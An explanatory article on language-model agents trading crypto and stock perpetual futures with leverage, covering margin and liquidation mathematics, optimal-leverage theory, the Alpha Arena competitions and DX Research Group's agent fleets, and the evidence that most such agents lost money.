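# Language model agents trading real money under extreme leverage

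## What is leveraged trading, and how does a language model do it?

A trading agent is a language model that repeatedly receives market and account data and returns orders, which software executes without human approval. Since October 2025, companies and researchers have given such agents real money, often to trade cryptocurrency contracts with exposure of 10 to 20 times their stake. Most are the same general-purpose models that answer questions and write code. Each model runs inside a harness, which consists of the prompt, the data the model receives, its tools, the user's settings, the checks on each order and the code that sends the order to an exchange. In an arena, several agents trade under the same rules and the organiser ranks them publicly.

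### Perpetual futures and margin

A trader with a long position gains when the price rises and loses when it falls. A short position does the reverse. Somebody who buys one Bitcoin for $100,000 in cash is long, and a 5% rise earns them $5,000, or 5% of their money. Leverage lets a trader hold a position larger than the money they put up. If the trader puts up only $5,000 for a position of one Bitcoin, the same 5% rise doubles their money and a 5% fall wipes it out.

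Crypto traders usually get this exposure through a perpetual future, a contract that follows an asset's price and never expires. *Fundamentals of Perpetual Futures* (He, Manela and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the economist Robert Shiller, who proposed it in 1993 for assets such as houses, whose prices are hard to observe. The exchange BitMEX brought it to crypto in 2016. By 2022, traders exchanged about $102 billion of perpetuals on the median day, two to three times the volume in the coins themselves. The buyer and seller of a Bitcoin perpetual agree on a price, but neither pays the other at the start or needs to own any Bitcoin. Each posts collateral, and the exchange moves gains and losses between their accounts as the price changes.

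A position's notional is its full market value, and its margin is the trader's own money behind it. Chosen leverage is notional divided by margin, and the trader sets it for each position. Effective leverage is the total notional of all positions divided by the value of the account. The two can differ greatly. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a fleet of agents run by the researchers' own company, DX Research Group. The fleet trades mostly with pretend money at live prices. Median chosen leverage was 5.0 and median effective leverage was 0.096. The agents set 5x on a typical trade but staked so little of the account that a 10% price move would have changed its value by about 1%.

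Most of the leveraged trades discussed below took place on Hyperliquid, an exchange that launched in 2023 and keeps its order book on a public blockchain. Under the rules in Hyperliquid's *Margining*, a new position requires margin equal to its size times the price, divided by the chosen leverage. The trader also picks a margin mode. Isolated margin reserves a fixed sum for one position and limits the loss to that sum. Cross margin, the default, pools the collateral of all positions, so the rest of the account can absorb a loss for longer but can also be lost. The exchange checks leverage only when a position opens. After that, a losing position becomes more leveraged even if the trader does nothing, because its margin shrinks faster than its notional value.

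### Liquidation

An exchange liquidates a position, or closes it by force, when the trader's equity drops below a minimum called the maintenance margin. It does this before the margin runs out so that there is money to pay the trader on the winning side. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* gives the maintenance margin as half the margin required at the coin's maximum leverage. According to Hyperliquid's *Margin tiers*, Bitcoin positions of up to $150 million can use 40x leverage, which requires 2.5% margin, so their maintenance margin is 1.25% of the position's notional value.

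This determines how far the price must fall to trigger liquidation. A long position with a notional value of 1 and leverage L has a margin of 1/L. If the price falls by a fraction f, the position loses f, which leaves a margin of 1/L − f. The floor is the maintenance margin rate m times the position's current value, so it falls to m(1 − f). Liquidation happens when the remaining margin reaches the floor, at f = (1/L − m)/(1 − m). Because m is small, this is close to 1/L − m.

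| Chosen leverage on Bitcoin | Margin behind $10,000 of notional | Approximate price fall that triggers liquidation | Round-trip fee as a share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | $5,000 | 48.75% | 0.18% |
| 5x | $2,000 | 18.75% | 0.45% |
| 10x | $1,000 | 8.75% | 0.9% |
| 20x | $500 | 3.75% | 1.8% |
| 40x | $250 | 1.25% | 3.6% |

The size of the fall that triggers liquidation also depends on the coin. Dogecoin's maximum leverage is 10x, which makes its floor 5%, so a 10x Dogecoin position is liquidated after a fall of roughly 5%. A Bitcoin position with the same leverage would stay open after an 8% fall.

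These distances are small for a market this volatile. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts Bitcoin's volatility in 2025 at about 42% a year, or about 2.2% a day. A price that moves randomly with that volatility has roughly an 8% chance of falling 3.75% below its starting point at some time within one day. The chance rises to about two in three over 17 days, the length of the competition that produced the example trade below.

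To liquidate a position, Hyperliquid first sends an order to close it on the open market, and the trader keeps any margin left over. For positions above $100,000, the first order covers only a fifth of the position. If equity falls below two thirds of the floor before the position is closed, a backstop fund takes over the position and its remaining margin. Hyperliquid decides when to liquidate using the mark price, which combines prices from other exchanges with its own order book, so that one odd trade does not set off a chain of forced sales.

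Traders try to get out earlier by leaving orders with the exchange. A stop-loss order closes the position once the price has moved against it to a set level, and a take-profit order closes it at a set gain. Both work while the trader is away, which suits an agent that checks the market only every few minutes. Neither guarantees a price. Hyperliquid's *Take profit and stop loss orders (TP/SL)* gives the example of a stop at $10 with a limit price of $10. If the price jumps from $11 to $9, the order will probably stay unfilled while the loss grows. A stop placed as a market order can fill at a price up to 10% worse, and 10% of notional is twice the margin of a 20x position.

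### Fees and funding

Exchanges charge fees on notional. For small accounts, Hyperliquid's *Fees* lists 4.5 basis points (hundredths of one percent) for an order that executes at once and 1.5 for one that waits in the order book. Opening and closing a position at the higher rate costs 9 basis points of notional, which is 1.8% of margin at 20x leverage. Ten such round trips cost 18% of margin, even if the price ends where it began.

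The second running cost is funding, a regular payment between longs and shorts. An ordinary future has to meet the asset's market price on the day it expires. A perpetual never expires, so exchanges use funding to keep its price close to the asset's. Longs pay shorts when the contract trades well above the asset, which rewards people for selling the contract, and shorts pay longs when it trades well below. Under Hyperliquid's *Funding* terms, funding is paid every hour. While the price gap is small, longs pay a base rate of 0.01% per eight hours, or 11.6% a year. The rate is capped at 4% an hour. Funding is also charged on notional, so at the base rate a 20x long pays about 0.6% of its margin each day.

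### The agent's loop

The best-documented trading loop is in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, an October 2025 post by the company that ran a competition among six models with $10,000 each. Every two to three minutes, the harness sends the model two pieces of text. The first is a fixed set of instructions on fees, position sizing and output format. The second gives current market and account data, but no news. For each of six coins, it lists recent prices at three-minute intervals, the funding rate, the number of contracts outstanding and technical indicators such as moving averages and the relative strength index, which compares recent gains with recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100. It also includes a shorter set of four-hour figures for longer context. The account data include the account's value, free cash, return so far and Sharpe ratio (average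 return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility), along with every open position's entry price and liquidation price.

The model returns a short structured record that lists a coin, an action (buy to enter, sell to enter, hold or close), a quantity, the leverage, the dollars at risk, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a brief justification. The record also gives an exit plan with a profit target, a stop-loss and an invalidation condition (an observable event that would void the reason for the trade). Code turns the record into orders. The model chooses the size of each position, so it has to calculate the risk in the text it generates.

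The model has no memory between calls. Nof1 left past decisions out of the prompt, and the main information carried from one call to the next was the exit plan that the harness listed beside each open position. An agent also could not add to an open position or close part of it.

Small details of the prompt mattered a lot. When early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order despite explicit notes, and mistook a rising market for a falling one. Nof1 reversed the order and the error went away. Fees were a harder problem. In early runs the agents traded constantly for tiny gains, and fees dominated the results. Nof1 then wrote a prompt that required exit plans and encouraged fewer, larger positions, and introduced leverage at the same time. Leverage alone cannot help, because it multiplies the gain and the fee equally. At any leverage, the price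 has to move 0.09% in the right direction to cover the fees for opening and closing a position, so if the changes worked, it was because the agents waited for bigger moves.

Other harnesses vary the same pattern. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, agents based on the models DeepSeek and Qwen return a coin, a buy, sell or hold decision, an amount, a stop and a target. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which 3,505 agents bought and sold small crypto tokens outright with their users' real money. Users set five sliders and wrote a strategy in plain language, and software compiled both into the prompt. Each call had to produce exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. Other software checked the token, the balance, the trade size and the acceptable price before any trade went out. The agent's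 credentials allowed it to swap tokens but not withdraw funds, so a model's mistakes could lose money in the market but could not send it elsewhere. The same company's later system, the one with the 5.0 median, trades perpetuals with isolated margin. It runs each agent every 15 minutes to 4 hours and gives it ten tools.

### One Bitcoin trade, worked through

Nof1 published one trade in full. At 10:10 a.m. New York time on October 19, 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,258.87, including $8,308.94 in free cash. It already held a long position in the coin XRP at 8x leverage, with a notional of $12,386.63. Bitcoin was trading at $107,982.50. In its reasoning text, the model described the price as breaking out of its recent range and decided to commit 40% of the free cash, $3,323, at 20x leverage. It placed an order to buy 0.62 Bitcoin with a stop at $106,361, a target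 of $111,000 and a confidence of 0.72. The plan would be void if the four-hour relative strength index fell back below 40.

The order filled at $108,026, so the notional was 0.62 × $108,026, or $66,976, and the margin was a twentieth of that, $3,349. The harness then reported a liquidation price of $103,972, which is 3.75% below entry and matches the predicted 1/20 minus 1.25%. This price also shows that the margin was isolated, because if the whole account had backed the position, it would not have been liquidated until Bitcoin fell to about $93,000. Together with XRP, the account now carried $79,363 of notional on $10,259, an effective leverage of about 7.7. If both coins had fallen 1%, the account would have lost about 7.7%.

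The stop was 1.5% below entry, much closer than the liquidation price. If it had filled at exactly that price, the loss would have been $1,032 before fees, which is a tenth of the account and slightly more than the $997 the model had entered as its risk. The target was 2.75% above entry and worth $1,844, or 55% of the margin. Fees for opening and closing the position come to about $61, and funding comes to roughly $10 at the rates in the prompts.

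These numbers also determine how often an agent must win to break even. A price with no tendency in either direction would reach this target before this stop about 36% of the time, and at that rate wins and losses cancel exactly before fees. Fees raise the break-even rate to 38%. To have an edge, meaning a repeatable ability to earn more than chance after costs, an agent would have to beat a break-even rate like this one over many trades.

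Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the harness called the model 443 times, and the Bitcoin position stayed open at every call. This is weak evidence of discipline, because the model reread its own plan every two minutes and had little reason to close the position while the price was between the stop and the target. At the last call, Bitcoin was at $110,857.50 and the position was up $1,756. The price then crossed $111,000, and the take-profit order closed the trade at a profit without another decision by the model.

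### Why more leverage can mean less growth

Over many trades, leverage has a cost beyond fees because gains and losses multiply, though a single trade at 20x can still go well. If a price rises 5% and then falls 5%, an unleveraged holder ends with 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 of the starting money, a loss of 0.25%. At 10x, with the exposure reset after the first move, the holder ends with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the starting money, a loss of 25%, which is 100 times as large.

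Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, derives the general rule. Let a price have an average return of μ a year and a volatility of σ. Compounded over a long time, money in that asset grows at a rate of μ − σ²/2. Leverage L multiplies both the return and the volatility, and because the volatility enters as a square, growth becomes

g = Lμ − L²σ²/2

if cash earns no interest. The first term rises in proportion to leverage and the second with its square, so growth climbs, peaks and then falls without limit. Setting the slope μ − Lσ² to zero gives the growth-maximising leverage, μ/σ². At twice that level growth is back to zero.

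If Bitcoin has a μ of 20%, which is generous, and a σ of 50%, the best leverage is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, which means keeping a fifth of the money in cash. Growth falls to zero at a leverage of 1.6. At 10x, g is 2 − 12.5 = −10.5 a year, which shrinks the median account to 61% of its starting value over 17 days. The average over all possible accounts is a gain of about 10%, because a few very large gains pull it up. Roughly one account in three finishes ahead, so a short contest at such leverage will regularly produce some impressive winners among agents with no skill.

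L here is effective leverage, so the comparable figure for Claude's trade is 7.7, not 20. The formula also assumes that the trader continuously adjusts the position to keep L constant, pays no fees or borrowing premium, and knows μ and σ for certain, and that returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Peters expects these assumptions to overstate the best leverage. For example, a long who pays the base funding rate of 11.6% a year on notional has a return of 8.4% instead of 20%, which lowers the best leverage from 0.8 to about 0.34. Continuous adjustment also rules out liquidation, because the trader sells a little each time the price falls. An agent that holds a fixed position until the exchange closes it doesn't have that protection.

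The inputs are also debatable. With the 42% volatility that Yu and colleagues measured for 2025, the best leverage is about 1.15 and the median 17-day loss at 10x is 27%. But holding Bitcoin lost 7.6% that year, which implies an average return of about 1%, and with that return the best long position was close to zero. Their backtest, which simulates trades on past prices, also shows the drag. The DeepSeek agent's account lost 43%, even though its average return, after subtracting what its exposure to Bitcoin would explain, was plus 278% a year. The account's volatility was 261% a year, and half the square of 2.61 is 3.4, a drag of 340 percentage points.

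*Leverage efficiency* (2011) credits the optimal-leverage result to Kelly in 1956 and Merton in 1969, and *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), a hostile reply to Peters's wider programme, arrives at the same formula and optimum. The dispute is over whether everyone should maximise long-run growth. Peters treats that as the natural default, while his critics regard it as one preference among many, and a cautious investor may well want less leverage than μ/σ². Maximising long-run growth is also the wrong goal for someone whose stake is topped up after every loss. Peters grants this with Kelly's example of a gambler on a weekly allowance, who does best to maximise the average return.

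Leverage of 10x could still be right for some traders, because μ is the average return on a trader's positions, not on Bitcoin itself. An agent that could forecast prices would have a higher μ than someone who just holds the coin. At 50% volatility, 10x maximises growth for an agent whose positions return an average of 250% a year on their notional value, before leverage.

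## What happened in the Alpha Arena competitions?

The Claude trade described above took place in Alpha Arena, a contest that Nof1 and its founder, Jay Azhang, started in October 2025 to see how well general-purpose language models trade with little guidance. In Season 1, six models traded crypto perpetuals for 17 days, and four lost at least 30% of their money. In Season 1.5, eight models each traded contracts on US stocks for two weeks under four sets of instructions, and 26 of the 32 accounts lost money. Season 2 had not started by late November 2026.

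### How Season 1 worked

Nof1 gave $10,000 each to OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The models traded perpetual futures on Bitcoin, Ether, Solana, BNB, Dogecoin and XRP on Hyperliquid. All six received the same prompt and numerical data, without news or memory. Nof1 used default sampling settings and gave no model extra training for trading. It set reasoning to the highest level for every model except Qwen3-Max, which went on to win. The agents' only goal was to maximise profit, but the harness also showed them their Sharpe ratios to discourage risky behaviour. The rules capped leverage at 20x, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language review of both seasons.

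Accounts of the contest give its start date as either October 17 or October 18. Claude's prompts include the number of minutes since trading started, which suggests a start at about 6:11 p.m. New York time on October 17, when it was already October 18 in Asia. The season closed at 5 p.m. New York time on November 3.

Nof1 chose crypto because the market never closes and anyone can check the trades on Hyperliquid's public blockchain. It used real money because paper trading leaves out live-market difficulties such as orders that fill at bad prices and better-informed traders on the other side. It allowed leverage because people mostly use Hyperliquid for leveraged trading, and because leverage produces outcomes and feedback sooner and stress-tests a model's risk management. Leverage does make an account rise or fall faster, but it magnifies luck as much as skill, so a 17-day contest at 10x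 gives no more information about forecasting ability than the same contest without borrowing. It does give much more information about which agents take positions that could ruin them.

The models also had trouble with the harness. In trial runs before the launch, Nof1's prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, and some models became indecisive until Nof1 defined the terms. Others misread their own exit plans. GPT-5 wrote a plan that depended on an "EMA20 reclaim", meaning a recovery above a moving average, and later could not work out how to apply it. A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.7 and set a target of 4,477.47, which it labelled a 0.5% gain, although a 0.5% gain would have been about 4,486. The model noticed the error in its reasoning, hesitated, and held the position instead of taking the profit.

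### How the lead changed

Most of the accounts were in profit at first. The Claude account from the worked example stood at $12,296 in the early hours of October 20, up 23% in under three days. Around October 22 the market turned, and Sina reported that most of the models went from profit to loss. By the evening of October 23, Qwen led with $13,242, DeepSeek was second with $12,246, and GPT-5 had lost 72%, according to ShiZhen AI's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%*.

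DeepSeek then overtook Qwen. After nine days it was up 125%, according to the news site Aigazine. The two Chinese models' combined gains peaked on October 27, when each had at least doubled its money, but most of those gains disappeared within a week. DeepSeek still led on October 31, but its gain was only 46%, according to Datawallet's guide *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. It lost more than a quarter of its balance over the last three days of the contest, and Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end", as Azhang put it.

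GPT-5 made the largest late recovery but still finished last. It was down about 75% on October 31, with roughly $2,500 left, and ended with between $3,700 and $4,100, a gain of around 50% or more in three days.

### Two sets of final standings

Published reports give two versions of the result. The crypto news site ForkLog took the balances in *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) from Azhang's post on the closing day. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* lists each model's profit or loss in dollars, and the often-repeated 63% loss for GPT-5 comes from its figure for that model.

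| Model | Final balance, Azhang's post | Final balance implied by Protos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 | +$1 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 | $0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 | +$1,120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 | −$1,116 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 | +$1,261 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 | −$393 |

Neither outlet explains the gap, but timing may account for it. The two versions agree almost to the dollar on Qwen and DeepSeek and differ by hundreds of dollars on the other four models. That would happen if the figures came from different moments around the close, when Qwen and DeepSeek held only cash and the others still had open positions. In an account with effective leverage of 10, a 2% price move changes the balance by 20%, which is about the size of the gaps for Claude and Gemini. A rise in prices between the two readings would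 also explain most of the directions. Protos's version has a higher balance for Claude, which rarely bet on falling prices, and lower balances for Gemini and GPT-5, which often did. Grok also often bet on falling prices, so it fits only if it happened to be betting on rising prices at the time.

Protos's figures are probably the final ones. Sina reported the same results, to the hundredth of a percent, a year later, and ForkLog noted at the time that the contest's website showed worse figures than Azhang's post. Qwen wins and GPT-5 comes last in both versions, and only Gemini and Grok change places. The six accounts together lost 28% of their $60,000 in Protos's version and 30% in Azhang's.

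The number of trades varied widely between agents. Protos counted 238 by Gemini and 38 by Claude, and Sina reported 43 by Qwen. Yet Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654 compared with Gemini's $1,331. Hyperliquid charges fees on the notional value of a position, so Qwen's positions must have been much larger. If the agents paid the full 9 basis points to open and close every trade, Qwen's average position was worth about $43,000, more than four times its starting money, and Gemini's was worth about $6,000.

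Each of the six agents made money on only 25% to 30% of its trades. At those rates, an agent's average win has to be 2.3 to 3 times its average loss to break even before fees. Azhang said afterwards that Nof1 had made the task hard on purpose by giving the models almost nothing but series of numbers, which language models handle poorly.

### Season 1.5: stocks and four modes

Season 1.5 opened on November 19, 2025, sixteen days after Season 1 closed. Nof1 kept the starting stake at $10,000 per account but ran four contests at once with eight models in each, for a total of 32 accounts and $320,000. It replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It also added Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, and a "mystery model" that turned out to be Grok 4.20, which xAI had not yet released. On December 8, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks* (Çelebi, 2025) reported the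 coming launch and the model's "stealth debut" in the arena.

The agents traded synthetic contracts on a platform called trade.xyz. These contracts follow the prices of Tesla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Palantir and the Nasdaq-100 index. News reports describe the agents as trading US stocks, but the agents never owned any shares. Liquidity and settlement on trade.xyz differ from those in an ordinary brokerage account.

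Each of the four contests, which Nof1 called modes, had its own instructions:

- **New Baseline** gave the agents a rewritten prompt, market news and company fundamentals. They also had a memory and could review their own past performance, both of which Season 1 had lacked.
- **Monk Mode** put survival and capital preservation first. Its prompt set risk limits and encouraged the agents to trade less.
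- **Situational Awareness** showed each agent its rank and its rivals' results, and made first place the goal.
- **Max Leverage** forced 20x leverage on every Nasdaq trade and 10x on every other trade.

The fullest descriptions of the modes are in ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) and Lu's *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a school science-fair paper that draws on Nof1's own pages. Sina says Max Leverage only lifted the leverage limit, but ForkLog and Lu both say high leverage was compulsory. However, the rule fixed only chosen leverage, not effective leverage.

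The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six finished in profit, according to a Bloomberg story republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). They did so even though the S&P 500 rose about 3% between November 19 and December 3, when scoring ended, by Lu's figures.

### Results by mode

The same models traded the same contracts over the same weeks in each mode, so comparing the modes is closer to an experiment than comparing the two seasons. The best data are Lu's, which come from CoinGlass rather than from Nof1's own reporting. CoinGlass is a website that displays the trading records of Hyperliquid accounts. Lu's data cover two of the modes and leave out Grok 4. They run to about December 12 because the accounts kept trading for nine days after the official close.

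| Model | Profit or loss, New Baseline | Fees | Profit or loss, Monk Mode | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | $966 | +$366 | $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | $907 | −$1,252 | $529 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | $1,299 | −$679 | $582 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 | $1,305 | +$730 | $1,923 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | $2,086 | −$1,915 | $364 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | $2,114 | −$1,045 | $1,830 |
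| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | $1,876 | −$1,094 | $1,067 |

All seven models did better in Monk Mode, where the average loss was 7%, compared with 41% in New Baseline. Lower fees explain only a small part of the difference, because the seven accounts paid about $4,000 less in fees but their combined result was about $23,900 better. Average leverage also changed little, falling from 8.8 to 8.1. Smaller positions may account for more of the difference. Lu gives one DeepSeek trade from each mode, a sale worth $28,040 in New Baseline and one worth $3,360 in Monk Mode, but two trades cannot establish a pattern.

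The size of the effect also depends on the date. At the official close on December 3, DeepSeek already had much more money under Monk Mode's cautious instructions, with $11,890 compared to about $7,900 in New Baseline. Grok 4.20 had less in Monk Mode, with $9,946 compared to $11,220 in New Baseline, and its Monk Mode account moved ahead only during the extra days. Each model had only one account in each mode, so the results don't show how much the outcome would have varied if Nof1 had run the contest again.

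In Situational Awareness, Grok 4.20 had the best result of the season with 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Qwen had made 43 in Season 1, but its two counts may not be comparable, because exchange records can split one order into many small trades. Lu reproduces a Grok purchase that appears as nine separate trades within three seconds.

Max Leverage is the least documented mode. ForkLog reported that on the first day Gemini's account had risen to $11,743 and DeepSeek had lost more than $1,000. Lu left the mode out of the analysis, arguing that high transaction fees made its account values misleading.

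The models' rankings changed a lot between the seasons. GPT-5 came last in Season 1, but GPT-5.1 had the second-highest average balance across the four modes in a table that Aigazine reported after the close. Qwen and DeepSeek, the only winners of Season 1, averaged $5,953 and $5,940 in the same table. The hosts of the technology podcast Limitless named Grok 4 the worst model of the season, while its successor won. Nof1 changed the assets, data, prompts and some of the models all at once, so these reversals cannot be traced to any one change.

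### What Grok 4.20 earned, and when

Grok 4.20 won Season 1.5, but sources give at least five different figures for its winning balance. They differ partly because some average its four accounts while others cover only the best one, and partly because the balances kept changing.

| Balance | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $11,211 (+12.11%) | Average of all four accounts | Two weeks to December 3 |
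| $11,139 | Average of all four accounts | After December 3, exact day not given |
| $11,220, then $10,314, then $10,048 | New Baseline | December 3, December 10, about December 12 |
| $9,946, then $10,582, then $10,366 | Monk Mode | December 3, December 10, about December 12 |
| $13,459 (+34.59%) | Situational Awareness | Undated, but Sina gives it as the season's result |
| $14,673 | Situational Awareness | Undated, though presented as final |
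| $16,171, $16,656 and $16,968 | Best account | Undated |

The 12.11% average is the most reliable figure for the season, since both Sina and Aigazine report it and Aigazine links it to the two official weeks. The best-supported total for the top account is $13,459. If that total is from December 3, then Lu's balances for that day and the 12.11% average imply that Grok finished with about $10,200 in Max Leverage, a small profit. That agrees with an undated Aigazine report that gives the same total and places all four Grok accounts near the top of the table.

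It is unclear which dates the higher totals come from. Aigazine published $14,673, $16,171 and $16,968 in separate articles, and the Limitless hosts gave $16,656 as the balance "at the end of season 1.5". If $16,656 were the balance on December 3, Grok must have lost about 30% in Max Leverage to average 12.11%. That is possible, but the same hosts also said that Grok won all four contests, and Lu's data contradict this for at least Monk Mode, where DeepSeek finished almost $2,000 ahead of Grok. The totals above $16,000 more likely come from another day, before or after scoring ended, so a 65% return should not be treated as the season's result.

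### New funding and the delayed Season 2

In May 2026 Nof1 raised $15 million. SUI Group, a listed company that holds the cryptocurrency SUI, invested $3 million and co-led the round with the hedge fund Karatage. Karatage owns 5.63% of SUI Group, and Karatage's two founders are SUI Group's chairman and chief investment officer. SUI Group says that its independent directors approved the deal and that it hopes to use Nof1's models to earn a return on its holdings.

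In its announcement, SUI Group argues that the losses in the arena "validated Nof1's core thesis" that today's models need special training and infrastructure to trade well. Azhang similarly told Bloomberg that month that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves." Both may be right, but Nof1 plans to sell that training and infrastructure, so poor results for ordinary models help its business. SUI Group also attributes the 6 profits in 32 results to both seasons, when all 32 results come from Season 1.5. With Season 1 included, 8 of 38 accounts made money.

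Season 2 had not yet run when Sina reviewed the project on November 27, 2026. Nof1 wrote in the autumn of 2025 that it was close to finalising the design, with better prompts and more statistical rigour. By May 2026 it planned to let the agents search the web, think for longer and carry out several steps before acting, and to enter models of its own. Sina also lists longer contests and comparisons with simple strategies, such as buying and holding, among the plans. After Season 2, Nof1 intends to open a platform where members of the public can build their own trading agents.

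## Do trading agents make money for the people who fund them?

Most of the trading agents on record have lost money, and researchers who looked for a repeatable edge have not found one. Alpha Arena, where Nof1 provided the trading money, is a small part of this evidence. The largest records come from two fleets run by DX Research Group (DXRG). DX Terminal Pro had 3,505 agents that bought crypto tokens outright with their users' money, and the later fleet, DXAP, trades perpetuals.

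### DX Terminal Pro: real money in memecoins

DX Terminal Pro ran from February 26 to March 18, 2026. Each user funded an account with real ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and an agent used it to trade 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business or asset behind them. Users could pause the agent or withdraw unspent ether, but they could not pick trades. All agents used the same Qwen model, and DXRG did not change the harness during the event. The market was partly a game whose rules from time to time eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders.

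Every swap cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise by almost 5% before an agent could sell it at a profit. On Hyperliquid, the required rise was 0.09%.

Barton and colleagues report that 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit and that the median account ended with 49.2% of its stake. Yet users withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ether they had deposited, or 92%. Neither of DXRG's papers explains why the median account lost about half its stake while users as a group lost 8%.

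Both figures can be true, because large accounts affect the total more than small ones do, while the median counts every account equally. Suppose most accounts were small, and that together they put in 10 of every 100 ether and each lost half, while large accounts put in the other 90 and lost 3%. The total would fall by only about 8%, but the median account would have lost half its ether. Owners could also take out ether that their agents had never spent, which counts towards the 92% even though it was never at risk.

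The agents traded about $20 million in total, so they paid about $460,000 in fees. At any ether price between $1,500 and $3,000, that is 3% to 6% of all deposits, which would explain a good part of the missing 8%. Fees of that size are far too small to halve an average account, so the accounts that lost half must have traded much more heavily for their size than the rest, or lost their money to other agents.

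Some groups of users did better. In their earlier paper, Barton and colleagues found that the share of users who made money was 4.2 times as high for those who gave concrete instructions, such as exit conditions, as for those who made vague requests, such as telling the agent to pick winners. Of the 87 owners who relied on the sliders and strategy forms and never used the chat, 41% made money, the highest rate of any active group, though most still lost money. DXRG did not assign people to these groups, so the difference may come from experienced traders writing better instructions.

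### DXAP against other Hyperliquid traders

DXAP opened on June 8, 2026. Its users build agents that trade about 100 perpetuals on Hyperliquid. Over the summer, between 91 and 117 agents were active at a time, nearly all running on Qwen3.7-Plus. A typical account started with $10,000 of pretend money. Only 6 of 19 users traded real money, in positions worth between $14 and $2,000, and they produced 5,035 fills (completed orders). DXRG analyses the real-money and paper accounts together, so its results mainly reflect paper trading.

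The simulation makes the agents' results look better than they would in real trading, because it fills every order at the current market price, charges no funding and liquidates positions later than Hyperliquid would. The agents still realised losses of $217,000 between June 8 and July 26, at a standard fee of 5.5 basis points per order. Barton and colleagues calculate that they would have lost $148,000 without fees. No user was in profit on July 12.

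To see how other traders did over the same days, DXRG sampled 1,961 accounts from Hyperliquid's leaderboard, each holding between $1,000 and $100,000.

| Measure, periods ending August 15, 2026 | DXAP agents | Hyperliquid sample |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money, over four days | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per round trip | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
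| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Share of entries that were long | about 78% | about 60% |

A leaderboard is a poor source of typical traders, because if it favours profitable accounts, the sample will have better results than the general public. The $1,000 minimum has a similar effect, because people who lose nearly everything drop out of the sample, while every active DXAP agent counts. Some of the accounts may also be bots. The weekly comparison covers 4,828 accounts, more than twice the stated sample, and Barton and colleagues do not explain the difference. Funding and trading costs bias the comparison the other way, because the Hyperliquid traders paid them and the simulation leaves them out.

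The short window is a bigger problem. The DXAP agents bet on rising prices much more often than the other traders, so a few days of falling prices would have been enough to put them behind. The loss of $217,000 over seven weeks is firmer evidence than the gap between 41% and 50%.

Barton and colleagues also report that positions held for more than a day earned a median of 0.23%, while those held for less than an hour lost 0.15%. Stop-losses close bad trades early, so the positions that last a day are disproportionately the ones that went well. The difference therefore does not mean that the agents would have earned more by waiting.

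### The capture gap

For 43.2% of the 6,400 positions that the fleet's agents closed by July 24, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours of entry. Yet the agents closed 49.3% of those positions at a loss, and kept at least half of the best available gain on only 13.3%. Barton and colleagues call this the capture gap and regard it as a failure to take profits.

A less flattering explanation is that the entries were no better than random. Even if a price moves randomly, a position will often be 3% ahead at some point during a day. Barton and colleagues measured volatility at entry, which ranged from about 0.3% an hour in the calmest sixth of positions to 1.75% in the most volatile sixth. At those levels, about 42% of randomly chosen positions would get 3% ahead within a day, almost exactly the share that the agents achieved. The median best gain for random positions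 would be about 2.4%, and the agents' was 2.48%. A typical DXAP trade also lasted only about two hours, so if the 24-hour window kept running after the agent closed the position, many of these peaks came too late for the agent to profit from them.

Better exits reduced the losses without producing a profit. Barton and colleagues tested a fixed stop-loss at 2% and a fixed target at 4% on the same positions, which improved the average result by 39 basis points. About 60% of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations. They tried 16 exit rules, and the best one still lost 9.5 basis points per position. Opening and closing a position costs 11 basis points at the standard fee, so even with the best exits, the agents' entries earned roughly nothing before costs.

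### The search for an edge

DXRG then looked for information that might give its agents an advantage. It collected about 77,000 candidate trading signals, which separated winning trades from losing ones no better than chance. Giving a model 770,000 tokens of extra context (a token is a word or part of one) did not measurably change the quality of its top picks. DXAP agents can also consult a research sub-agent, a second model that studies the market and makes recommendations. DXRG found no benefit across 120 of these recommendations.

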